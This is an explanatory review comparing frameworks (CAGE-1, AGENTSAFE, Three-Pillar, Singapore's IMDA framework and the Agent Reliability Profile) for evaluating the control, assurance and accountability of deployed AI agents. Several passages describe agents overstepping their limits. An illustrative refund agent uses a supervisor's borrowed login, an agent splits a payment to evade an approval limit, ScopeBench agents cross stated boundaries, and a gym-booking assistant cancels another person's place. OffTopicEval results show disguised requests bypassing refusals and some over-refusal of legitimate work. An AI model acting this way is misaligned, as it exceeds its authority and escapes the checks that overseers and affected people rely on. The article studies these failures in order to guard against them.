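# Frameworks that evaluate AI agents for control, assurance and accountability

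## What is there to evaluate in a deployed AI agent besides task success?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and uses tools to act, whereas a chatbot only answers. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like call another program, change a file, message a customer or issue a payment instruction. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, points out that people can correct or ignore text before it does any harm, but an action may already have exposed data or created an obligation by the time anyone looks at it.

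Large companies already run such agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' own figures. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes a week.

Much AI evaluation checks only whether the output is accurate and relevant, or whether the task got done. An organisation that lets an agent act in its systems also needs to know whether the agent stayed within its authority, whether anyone can prove that, and who is accountable for the result. Since 2025 several groups have proposed frameworks that address these questions together. One is CAGE-1, an independent technical report by a single author. Another is the Agent Reliability Profile ("the Profile") of Hsu and colleagues, a document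 that states a limited claim of reliability for one agent in one setting and gives the evidence for it. The Profile is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues name compiling Profiles for real agents as the next step.

### What a deployment adds to a model

A model has no access to other systems until an organisation connects it to them. A deployment is one agent as an organisation runs it, with all of these connections. Hsu and colleagues list what an evaluator would have to record to identify one: the model and its version, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes its requests on to the tools) and its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the environment it runs in, the accountable owner, and when this configuration was in force. Where several agents work together, the evaluator also needs to know which of them may delegate what, and how credentials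 pass between them.

The time of an evaluation matters because deployments can change without anyone deciding that they should. An agent that was safely contained last month may no longer be after a vendor updates the model, a team adds a tool, or an administrator widens a role.

An agent's credentials matter at least as much as its model. If the same agent product were installed once in a sealed test environment with read-only access and once with credentials for the live systems, both copies would get the same benchmark score, but only the second could do damage.

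Many organisations now build and run their agents on an agent platform, which is shared software with services such as identity, tool access and logging. The control plane is the part of the platform that decides what each agent may do and enforces those decisions while the agent runs. If an agent requests a transfer of funds and its role does not include transfers, the control plane blocks the request and logs the attempt. Stripe's platform connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and alter their own agents. One well-built control protects every agent on such a platform, but Hsu and colleagues point out that a fault such as an over-broad credential template would also affect every agent at once, and that an evaluator who looked only at individual agents could miss it.

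### Control, assurance and accountability

Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots to an online shop and asks for her $180 back. The shop's AI support agent finds the order, checks the returns policy and refunds the right card. It gets full marks on any test of task success.

In this example, the shop lets the agent refund up to $50 on its own. For this refund, the agent used a supervisor's login without the supervisor's knowledge, because the login happened to be stored in the support software. The shop's records do not show which agent acted or who approved the refund. The team that set up the agent has since disbanded, and nobody took over the agent.

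Control means keeping an agent's actions within its authority and the organisation's policy. A single measure that does this, such as the $50 limit, is also called a control. In the shop's case, control failed even though the amount was right. Assurance is evidence that gives others justified confidence that the controls work, and the shop has none. Accountability means that a named person or body has to answer for the agent's actions and their consequences, and the shop has no such person or body.

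Repairing the faults one at a time shows that they are separate. If the shop gives the agent its own credentials and a $200 limit, the same $180 refund falls within the agent's authority, which fixes control. But if an auditor asks how the shop knows this, it can still only answer that it set the agent up that way. The shop can provide assurance by keeping a reliable record of every refund and the authority behind it, and by testing whether the agent can get a $201 refund through. Accountability would still be missing, because nobody would be responsible for acting if the agent wrongly refunded a thousand customers. Naming an owner on the first day would have given the shop somebody to call, but the $180 would still have gone out under the supervisor's login.

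The boots example is invented, but the pattern is familiar. Sure lists agents that call the right tool under the wrong authority, or finish a workflow but lose the evidence of how they did it, and describes how responsibility becomes unclear among business owners, platform teams, model providers and security staff. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* covers design principles from staff of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and their co-author at the research organisation MITRE. It explains that agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, so nobody can tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. The principles would give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that attendees at a NIST workshop on AI incidents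 with more than 400 participants likewise stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems, know who is responsible for what, and have usable evidence.

These terms have no settled meaning. Sure uses "assurance" mainly about the past, to mean that the organisation can prove how and why the agent acted. Hsu and colleagues apply it to future behaviour, defining an agent's reliability as assurance that it will operate within its limits. A complete log provides the first kind of assurance but only part of the second, because an agent that has stayed within its limits so far may never have met a case that would lead it to exceed them.

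### Three objects of evaluation

An evaluator can examine the model or product, the organisation's processes, or the deployment. People easily confuse these because each can be called "evaluating the AI". The table adapts a scheme from Hsu and colleagues.

| Object | Question | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or product | Does it perform and behave well on defined tasks? | Developers' documentation, benchmark results | How a particular buyer has configured it |
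| The organisation's processes | Does the organisation manage AI risk soundly? | Policies, audits, certificates | What any one agent can do, and does |
| Deployment | What may this agent do in this setting, and does it keep to that? | Tests in its own environment, records of its operation | Other deployments, and this one after a change |

Hsu and colleagues add two layers: identity schemes and the controls that act while an agent runs. Both are part of a working deployment, so an evaluator of the deployment will encounter them.

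Their example is an agent that sorts out failed payments at a bank. The vendor's tests show that the product reconciles accounts reliably, and the bank's risk committee has ruled that no agent may move money by itself. The agent's credentials could still allow a transfer. To find out, somebody has to examine the deployment and try one. The Profile would record the result as a claim that holds only within a stated "operating boundary" of autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls.

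### Do the established frameworks reach the deployment?

Hsu and colleagues claim that the established governance frameworks assess institutions and "do not assess any particular deployed agent". This claim is worth checking against what the frameworks contain, because it supports the case for their own Profile, which would supply the layer they say is missing.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any size and sector. The framework's central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), sorts the work into four functions: govern (set roles and policies), map (establish the context and the risks), measure (test and monitor) and manage (act on the results). Each function has a list of outcomes for the organisation to reach. Hsu and colleagues object that the framework has no metric, threshold or benchmark, does not specify what counts as evidence, and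 lacks the concepts of agent autonomy, action and operating domain.

Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting, monitor the behaviour of the system and its components in production, and regularly evaluate safety, including by showing that the system can fail safely when pushed beyond what it knows. Assessors who did not build the system should take part in the assessments. Under "govern", NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of AI systems, document roles, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. A shop that did all this properly would have tested its refund agent and known who was responsible for it.

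The criticism is more justified when applied to method. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and lists the lack of agreement on sound ways to measure risk as an open problem. One company could therefore run a thousand hostile trials while another watched an afternoon's demonstration, and both could record the same outcome as met. In a later NIST report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote practitioners who repeatedly call for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment.

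Hsu and colleagues are partly wrong about the concepts in NIST's framework. NIST defines AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy and describes arrangements between people and AI that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. The framework's "map" function covers the intended setting and the scope of application. However, the framework has no graded scale of autonomy, and none of the outcomes in its Core refers to a system's credentials or permissions. The supervisor's stored login would come up, if at all, under a general heading such as security.

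NIST is revising the framework, but it isn't clear that the revision is meant to close this gap. The online edition (NIST, 2023) now opens with a notice citing the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which includes instructions to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is working on agents separately, in an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative's aims include ways to authenticate agents and limit their permissions, and methods for testing and assurance.

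ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. Accredited outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Hsu and colleagues call it the closest thing to certification now available, but object that the certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

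Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* argues that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already supply the structure that security teams need. The organisation gives each agent an owner, a stated purpose and a limited scope of access, registers it, reviews it periodically, logs what it does and retires it when it is no longer needed. These sensible steps would have caught the orphaned refund agent, but the article presents them as general duties applied to agents and concedes that applying them is the hard part. Its claim that the structure exists is compatible with the opposing claim that nobody has fixed what evidence each agent must produce. Neither side quotes a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, so it remains unclear how far the standard's requirements apply to a single deployment.

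The EU AI Act is a law that sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to the high-risk ones. Hsu and colleagues list these duties as conformity assessment, risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and robustness. They object that the Act leaves the operational reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured, and that it requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. This objection is the weakest part of their case as they present it. Their general complaint that governance frameworks take the enterprise as their unit fits the Act less well than it fits a management standard, because logging and robustness are properties of a particular system. They also cite no article of the Act to show that its duties do not require measurement.

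Enforcement cannot settle the point for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The gap in US bank guidance

Banks might seem better placed than most to evaluate agents, because their supervisors have published guidance on testing models since 2011. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2), describes much of what an evaluator of agents would want. Under it, a bank validates a model, generally before first use, compares its outputs with later outcomes, keeps monitoring it, and has independent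 experts challenge it.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) repeats the exclusion in its own bulletin. The guidance still covers other AI models that meet its definition of a model as a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates.

Hsu, who once led the OCC as Acting Comptroller, and colleagues say that the exclusion has left a vacuum in what supervisors expect. That is fair as far as a shared method goes, but in the same footnote the agencies tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. Even if the guidance covered agents, it would bind banks only loosely, because the agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and state that they will not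 criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

KPMG (2026) noted in April that the agencies expected to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

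## Which areas do the frameworks cover?

Four recent frameworks evaluate deployed agents, but they divide the evaluation into quite different areas. CAGE-1 has the most detailed list, so it comes first here.

### CAGE-1's layers and dimensions

CAGE-1, which Sure published in July 2026, is a method for evaluating AI agents. It builds on two earlier reports by Sure, which describe how a company should govern the knowledge its AI systems draw on and how it should build the control plane beneath its agents. After the evaluation, the organisation decides whether to approve, restrict, repair, reject or keep monitoring the agent. Sure presents CAGE-1 as neither a product certification nor a regulatory safe harbour.

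Sure separates five layers of evaluation:

- **Capability:** Can the agent perform the task?
- **Control:** Can it do so within its authority and the organisation's policy?
- **Assurance:** Can the organisation prove how and why the agent acted?
- **Prebind Assurance:** Can the organisation prove that its controls stop or change an invalid action before it takes effect?
- **Operational trust:** Can the organisation safely extend the agent to more users, workflows and environments?

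Prebind Assurance, Sure's own term, differs from ordinary assurance because a company may have a perfect record of a payment that should never have gone out. Operational trust concerns scale. A refund agent that works safely in one shop may not be safe in ten countries with different consumer laws.

The evaluator then scores the agent's maturity on twelve dimensions. Most of the failures in the table below come from Sure's examples, but those for planning control, operational readiness and business fitness are invented.

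| Dimension | Question | A failure under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Does the agent act under the right user, role and delegation? | A procurement agent picks the right supplier but acts under the wrong delegated authority |
| Policy enforcement | Do company policies apply at every stage, from planning to the evidence kept afterwards? | The policy check runs only after the agent has produced its response |
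| Retrieval trust | Are the documents the agent looks up authorised, current and traceable? | An HR agent answers a question about leave from an outdated policy page |
| Memory integrity | Is the agent's stored memory accurate, limited in scope and time, and revocable? | The HR agent applies an exception that the company once made for a different employee |
| Tool safety | Are tool calls authorised, valid, observable and, where possible, reversible? | A finance agent summarises the policy correctly, then calls the wrong approval tool |
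| Planning control | Do business rules, permissions and risk thresholds limit the agent's plans? | An agent splits one large payment in two to stay under an approval limit |
| Human oversight | Are the points for approval, escalation and review in the right places? | An IT agent restarts a live system without anyone's approval |
| Audit and replayability | Can the organisation reconstruct and replay what the agent did? | The logs survive only as fragments that nobody can piece together |
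| Conflict and boundary handling | When policy, memory, documents and tools disagree, does the system resolve the conflict before the action takes effect? | The agent remembers paying a vendor before and treats that as approval to pay again |
| Failure behaviour | Does the agent stop, hold back or escalate when conditions are unsafe? | The agent carries out a repair although its evidence is incomplete |
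| Operational readiness | Can the organisation monitor, test, patch and retire the agent? | An agent keeps running on its old credentials after its project has ended |
| Business fitness | Does the agent produce measurable value without unmanaged risk? | An agent passes every safety check but saves nobody any work |

Sure does not match the dimensions to the layers, and they correspond only loosely. Most of the dimensions concern control. Assurance falls mainly under audit and replayability, but the question about Prebind Assurance is part of conflict and boundary handling. No dimension directly covers capability, although an agent that could not do its job would presumably score badly on business fitness.

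None of CAGE-1's twelve dimensions is named accountability or covers who answers for the agent, even though Sure writes that the framework "treats accountability as an evaluation dimension, not an afterthought". The evaluator does have to record a business owner when describing the agent, and Sure includes ownership of bad outcomes in a separate list of five barriers to trust. But someone who scored only the twelve dimensions could miss that the refund agent's team had disbanded.

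The amount of evidence Sure would require depends on what the agent can do. An agent that summarises public help pages would need much less than one that can issue refunds or change access rights.

### AGENTSAFE: from a list of risks to controls

Sure starts from the properties that an agent and its surroundings should have, whereas *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) starts from what could go wrong. It uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks sorted by cause and domain, and aims to turn these risks into controls for designing an agent, running it and auditing it afterwards.

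The framework has nine components, one for each letter of its name. Khan and colleagues illustrate most of them with a hospital agent that reads and summarises patients' records, and a single risk is enough to show how the components connect:

1. The team lists everything the agent can do, including opening patient records. It matches this ability to the risk that the agent will leak identifiable data, and enters the pair in a risk register.
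2. Engineers write the corresponding policy as code. The agent may read records but not alter them.
3. Before launch, testers run scenarios designed to make the agent leak data.
4. Once the agent is live, a rules engine compares each query with the list of patients assigned to the clinician who asked, and blocks any other query.
5. If the agent keeps trying, the system can slow it down, pause it, cut it off from sensitive resources or shut it down. It can also leave the agent running in a restricted mode.
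6. Cryptographically signed records let a compliance officer reconstruct which files the agent opened and why.
7. Specialists who attack the live agent to find weaknesses add any new attack to the test scenarios.

The remaining component deals with the organisation. It includes a table of who is responsible for what and a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence.

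This design is attractive because every control has a stated reason and every listed risk has a test. However, the later steps depend on the first. If the team forgets that the agent can also send email, nobody will write a rule or a test for leaks by email, and the agent could still do well on all the existing tests. Khan and colleagues accept that the catalogue needs additions for agents, such as "plan drift", in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal. They provide a plan for validating the framework but no results.

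### The Three-Pillar framework

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses only three headings: transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. The first two are largely about records. Transparency means logging the agent's life cycle, from its initial goals and permissions to its completion or termination. Accountability means keeping "decision journals" that show the inputs, reasoning and policy conditions behind each action. Both sets of records should include human approvals and overrides.

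Cheng and colleagues use "trustworthiness", their third pillar, to mean human oversight and the enforcement of policy, not an overall verdict on the agent. In one passage they call the pillar "human oversight". An organisation writes hard rules, which block an action or send it to a person, and soft rules, which raise a warning. For instance, a payment above a set threshold triggers a hard rule, while trading in volatile shares triggers a soft one. If a rule needs interpretation, a language model can help to judge whether it applies.

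The three pillars support a gradual reduction in supervision. An agent starts by giving advice and, three stages later, acts on its own within policy limits. Cheng and colleagues want each step to depend on demonstrated reliability, but they do not specify how reliable an agent must be or how to measure this. They also state that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

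### Singapore's framework

The fourth framework is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. This version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework offers guidance to organisations that build or buy agents, and has no scores or pass marks. Its four "dimensions" are closer to stages of work than to properties of an agent.

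Under the first, an organisation assesses and limits the risks before it builds anything. The factors it considers include whether the agent can reach sensitive data and whether anyone can undo its actions. Version 1.5 adds the system's complexity and reliance on outside suppliers. The organisation then restricts the agent's tools, access and freedom to plan, and gives it its own identity. In one case study, Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It does not handle the last 10%, which include changes to security settings.

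The second dimension, "make humans meaningfully accountable", covers the division of duties within the organisation and with its suppliers, and the design of human approval. The third covers technical controls, testing, gradual release, monitoring and now a process for reviewing changes, because the effects of a small change to one agent can spread through a complex system.

The fourth concerns the people who use the agent. IMDA wants organisations to tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and to train staff who build it into their work. Version 1.5 expands on the loss of what IMDA calls tradecraft. If agents take over the simple tasks that new staff used to learn from, the organisation may eventually have nobody who can do the job when an agent fails.

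The four dimensions may not be final. IMDA asks readers whether there should be others. On 7 October 2026, a minister told parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*.

### Same words, different contents

The next table sorts the contents of the four frameworks by what they do, whatever their authors call them.

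| Framework | Control | Assurance | Accountability | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1 | Most of the twelve dimensions, including authority, policy, tools and failure behaviour | Audit and replay; proof before an action takes effect | A recorded business owner, but no dimension | Business value |
| AGENTSAFE | Coded policies, live monitoring, graduated shutdown, restricted modes | Tests drawn from a risk register; signed records; a safety case | A table of roles | Fairness and societal impact as subjects for tests |
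| Three-Pillar | Policy rules and human approval, under "trustworthiness" | Life-cycle logs and decision journals, under "transparency" and "accountability" | Records that help to assign responsibility, but no set roles | Four stages of growing autonomy |
| Singapore | Limits on tools, access and autonomy; technical safeguards | Tests before release; monitoring and audits afterwards | Duties for leaders, teams, users and suppliers | Information for users; preserving staff skills |

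All four frameworks cover human approval of risky actions, each under a different heading. Sure treats it as a dimension called human oversight. Khan and colleagues put it under guardrails, next to restrictions on software access. Cheng and colleagues include it in trustworthiness, and IMDA includes it in making humans accountable. A company that compared only the tables of contents could wrongly conclude that some frameworks omit it.

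Two frameworks can use the same word for different requirements, most clearly in the case of "accountability". A company with an excellent decision journal could satisfy Cheng and colleagues even if nobody was in charge of the agent. Naming a director and allocating duties would be a good start on IMDA's second dimension, even if the company's logs were useless. Cheng and colleagues use "transparency" to mean records that supervisors and auditors can inspect, whereas IMDA mostly uses it for what an organisation tells its users, such as the fact that they are dealing with an agent. Anyone who claims that an agent meets a standard of "accountability" or "transparency" therefore needs to name the framework they are using.

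Some areas, most obviously business fitness, receive serious attention in only one framework. IMDA tells organisations to weigh a proposed agent's risks against its benefits, but only Sure has the evaluator score the agent's business value. This is worth evaluating because an agent that achieves nothing does not justify even a small risk, but it fits the scoring system badly. In a worked example, Sure gives business fitness a 3 out of 4, the level for behaviour that software enforces while the agent runs, and it is hard to see how software could enforce business value.

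Fairness matters more for some agents than anything on Sure's list, but Sure has no dimension for it. A recruitment agent could score well throughout CAGE-1 and still reject suitable candidates unfairly, unless the company had a policy against this and a way of detecting breaches. Khan and colleagues include fairness in their test scenarios and propose measuring whether an agent's decisions disproportionately affect certain groups. IMDA lists biased actions, such as in hiring, as one of five types of harm, but it doesn't include fairness among the main properties it suggests testing before release, which are task execution, policy compliance, tool use and robustness.

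Only IMDA's framework covers the skills of the staff who work with the agent in any detail. The other three frameworks also depend on those skills, because each at some point sends difficult cases to a person who can judge them.

### Do the dimensions measure separate things?

A list of twelve dimensions suggests twelve separate measurements. Sure's worked example gives reason to doubt this. A finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. Sure scores seven of the dimensions from 0 to 4, once without CAGE-1's controls and once with them:

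| Dimension | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | 2 | 4 |
| Policy enforcement | 2 | 4 |
| Tool safety | 1 | 4 |
| Audit and replayability | 1 | 4 |
| Conflict and boundary handling | 1 | 4 |
| Failure behaviour | 1 | 4 |
| Business fitness | 3 | 3 |

The case is illustrative, so the scores are the author's judgements, not measurements, but they still show how the dimensions work. If no software checks for the approval before the payment goes out, nothing enforces the policy, the payment tool is unsafe, and the agent pays when it should have stopped. That one missing check lowers three scores. It probably also contributes to the low score for conflict handling, because nothing prevents the agent from treating an earlier payment to the same vendor as permission. The audit score is more independent, since the company could install the check and still keep no usable record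 of its decisions.

The seven scores do not include human oversight, even though the missing item is a person's approval. If Sure had scored oversight, the same fault would presumably have lowered that score.

The dimensions overlap because of how they are defined. Policy enforcement covers policies on retrieval, memory and tools, which each have their own dimension, and tool safety requires tool calls to comply with policy. The Three-Pillar framework also has overlap, on a smaller scale. An organisation that loses its record of a human approval falls short on both transparency and accountability.

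Overlap between the dimensions does little harm when people use them as a list of questions, and it can even help. Sure argues that the larger risk with agents is "uncontrolled composition", where parts that are valid on their own conflict once an agent combines them. The HR agent gets the leave question wrong partly because of an old web page and partly because of an irrelevant memory. If one reviewer examines retrieval and another examines memory, either could find the problem.

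Counting or averaging the scores causes problems. Six low scores might come from six faults or from two, and a manager needs to know which before setting a repair budget. An average also gives extra weight to any control that affects many dimensions, whether or not it prevents the most harm. Evaluators could avoid much of this by recording each fault once and listing the dimensions it affects.

They could also measure the overlap directly by switching off one control at a time in a test copy of an agent and seeing which scores change. With scores from enough agents, a statistician could check which dimensions' scores rise and fall together. None of the four frameworks comes with the scores of real agents needed for this, so how far the dimensions overlap in practice is unknown.

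### Breadth or a narrow claim?

All four frameworks are meant to cover many areas, whereas the Agent Reliability Profile makes only a limited claim about one agent.

The main argument for a narrow claim is that a test can prove it false. For example, if the claim is that a finance agent cannot send more than $50,000 in one payment without a finance approver's consent, a tester can try to make it do so, and a single success refutes the claim. No single result would refute the claim that an agent is trustworthy, or that its planning control deserves a 3.

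A narrow claim also lets testers work out how much testing is enough. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the system should halt any unauthorised attempt to open patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. If the trials are independent, a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident of that rate. Khan and colleagues propose 50 to 100 scenarios in total. Even 100 successes out of 100 would leave a failure rate of almost 3% plausible, which is about thirty times what the claim permits. Testers can run each scenario many times, but the more areas they have to cover, the fewer runs each area gets.

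The argument for breadth is that an agent can satisfy a narrow claim and still do what its owner feared. The finance agent might split the $75,000 into two payments of $37,500, or pay an approved amount into a fraudster's account. Tests of the $50,000 limit would reveal neither problem. Somebody has to ask a wider question about the agent's plans or its sources of information before anyone thinks to test for them.

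The broad lists are most useful at the start of an evaluation, for choosing which narrow claims to test. Under planning control, for example, the evaluator might claim that the agent cannot get around a payment limit by splitting the payment, and then try to make it do so. If nobody can write a testable claim for a dimension, it may still be worth discussing, but a score for it would mean little.

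Singapore launched a starter kit for testing AI agents on 14 October 2026, building on its framework, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit's checks cover the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes, whether it respects its permissions and whether the safeguards work. These belong mainly to the first and third of the framework's four dimensions. The checks listed in the article do not cover the division of duties or the skills of staff, which call for other methods. An evaluator could phone the agent's named owner and ask what they would do if it failed that afternoon, or switch the agent off for a day and see whether staff can still do the work.

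## How is the scope of an evaluation drawn?

Evaluators need to know exactly what a narrow claim covers before they can test it, and the question "is this agent reliable?" leaves that open. Suppose the shop's refund agent decides correctly on 98 of every 100 ordinary returns. That may be good enough if a member of staff reads each decision before any money moves. If the same model pays out alone on 10,000 returns a month, about 200 customers a month get a wrong decision. If the shop then has the same model handle warranty claims too, the 98% figure is little guide to its accuracy on those claims, because nobody measured it on them.

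Some evidence suggests that the setting matters this much. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which measures whether agents are consistent and robust as well as accurate, found that over 24 months of model development, reliability improved moderately in highly structured environments and barely at all on open-ended tasks. A heading in MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) reads "Agents need to be scoped to be measured." The FSB is the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

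### Where the Profile comes from

The Agent Reliability Profile is an attempt to set these conditions before testing starts. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began with speed tests for AI hardware and software. MLCommons (2025) asked its community which evaluations they would need if they were deciding whether to launch an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. Representatives of 34 organisations attended a summit on the subject.

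In December 2025, MLCommons (2025) published a prototype "maturity ladder" that rates agent products on specific tasks, such as booking flights. MLCommons asks whether each product can do the task and, separately, whether it stays within the tasks it supports. Both questions are about the product, whereas the Profile covers one deployment of a product.

Six authors from MLCommons, the universities of Cambridge, Pennsylvania and Edinburgh, and other organisations wrote the September 2026 draft. Hsu also co-chairs MLCommons' working group on financial services, which includes several banks. Hsu and colleagues argue that sponsorship by a non-profit reduces commercial conflicts of interest. It doesn't remove them, because MLCommons' members include technology companies and the banks in the working group could issue Profiles themselves.

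Two US banking associations had already proposed something similar in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Their "nutrition label" would have a standard set of facts and an extra layer for riskier cases. The journal also reported on 4 November that the OCC had released guidance for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, so the supervisory gap that Hsu and colleagues described in September may have narrowed.

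### The four axes

Hsu and colleagues borrow their basic idea from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the operating conditions. A car that can drive itself on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy lane. Because agents can take many more kinds of action than a car, the Profile fixes four things: how much the agent does alone, where it works, what it may do and what contains it. In symbols, the scope of a deployment D is

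S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

| Symbol | Meaning | What would falsify this part |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier: how much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue | Approval logs show that people approve by reflex |
| O | Operational design domain: the setting the agent is meant for | The agent carries on after a task has left its domain |
| A+ | Permitted classes of action | The agent's credentials allow a class outside this set |
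| A− | Prohibited classes of action | The agent's credentials allow one of these classes |
| C | Control envelope: the containment around the agent | A documented control is missing from the running system |

Hsu and colleagues give one test for both action sets, which appears in the row for A+. The row for A− follows from that test because everything in A− lies outside A+. The separate list of prohibitions is still useful because, under the Profile, an attempt at a prohibited action can count as a failure even if a control blocks it.

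**Autonomy tier.** The Profile has five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | Nobody needs to: a person is doing the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
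| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, within limits that software enforces | The system, by entering a tested safe state as far as possible |

A sixth label, U, marks a deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. A higher tier is not always riskier. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

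The organisation's own settings are only the starting point for choosing a tier. If the software asks for approval but people approve everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, not T2. The tiers differ from the scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which also has five levels but grades how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume for an agent. That scale's labels are easy to confuse with the Profile's, because "A3" means supervised work on multi-step tasks in the scale but drafting in the Profile.

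An **operational design domain** covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from handling complaints to margin calls, and expect the list to grow. They standardise only the form of the description, so each institution has to fill in its own details. They think the approach could work outside finance, but experts in each field would need to write the domains.

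The agent also has to notice when it has left its domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight language models instructions for 21 narrow jobs and then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. With English questions, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of those asked plainly, but only 29% of those reworded to look like part of the job. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 70% to 4%. Mistral 24B still refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. These are 2025 models answering questions, so the rates may not apply to newer agents taking actions. The results suggest that testers should disguise some out-of-domain requests and also check that the agent still accepts the work it is supposed to do.

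**Action classes.** The Profile has twelve classes, in rough order of how hard the action is to undo and how much follows from it:

| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score a transaction | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully |
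| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
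| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents | The scale says only "amplifying" |

On this axis alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Reading very sensitive data can change that ranking, so the Profile records data sensitivity and five other modifiers, such as the range of people affected, alongside the tier.

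The tester checks what the agent's credentials allow, because a written rule may not be enforced anywhere. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a place, so the assistant was able to cancel the spot of the person ahead of him, and then could not restore it. An agent may also cross limits it has been told about. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot benchmark, agents crossed stated boundaries in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, when they could not reach the goal otherwise.

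**Control envelope.** Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls in six layers. Four of the layers apply to any agent: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment. For example, the model might have to write out a plan before acting, the tools might cap the size of a payment, the harness might wait for approval, and the environment might block connections to outside networks. The fifth layer governs communication between agents, and the sixth covers agents built on a shared platform, which can have its own Profile. The Profile records which controls a bank has chosen and tests whether they are real, but it does not specify which ones the bank must have.

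The four axes depend on one another. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives one reason: people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so it can work reliably only with a narrower range of actions. A bank that moves an agent from T2 to T4 may therefore have to shorten A+ as well.

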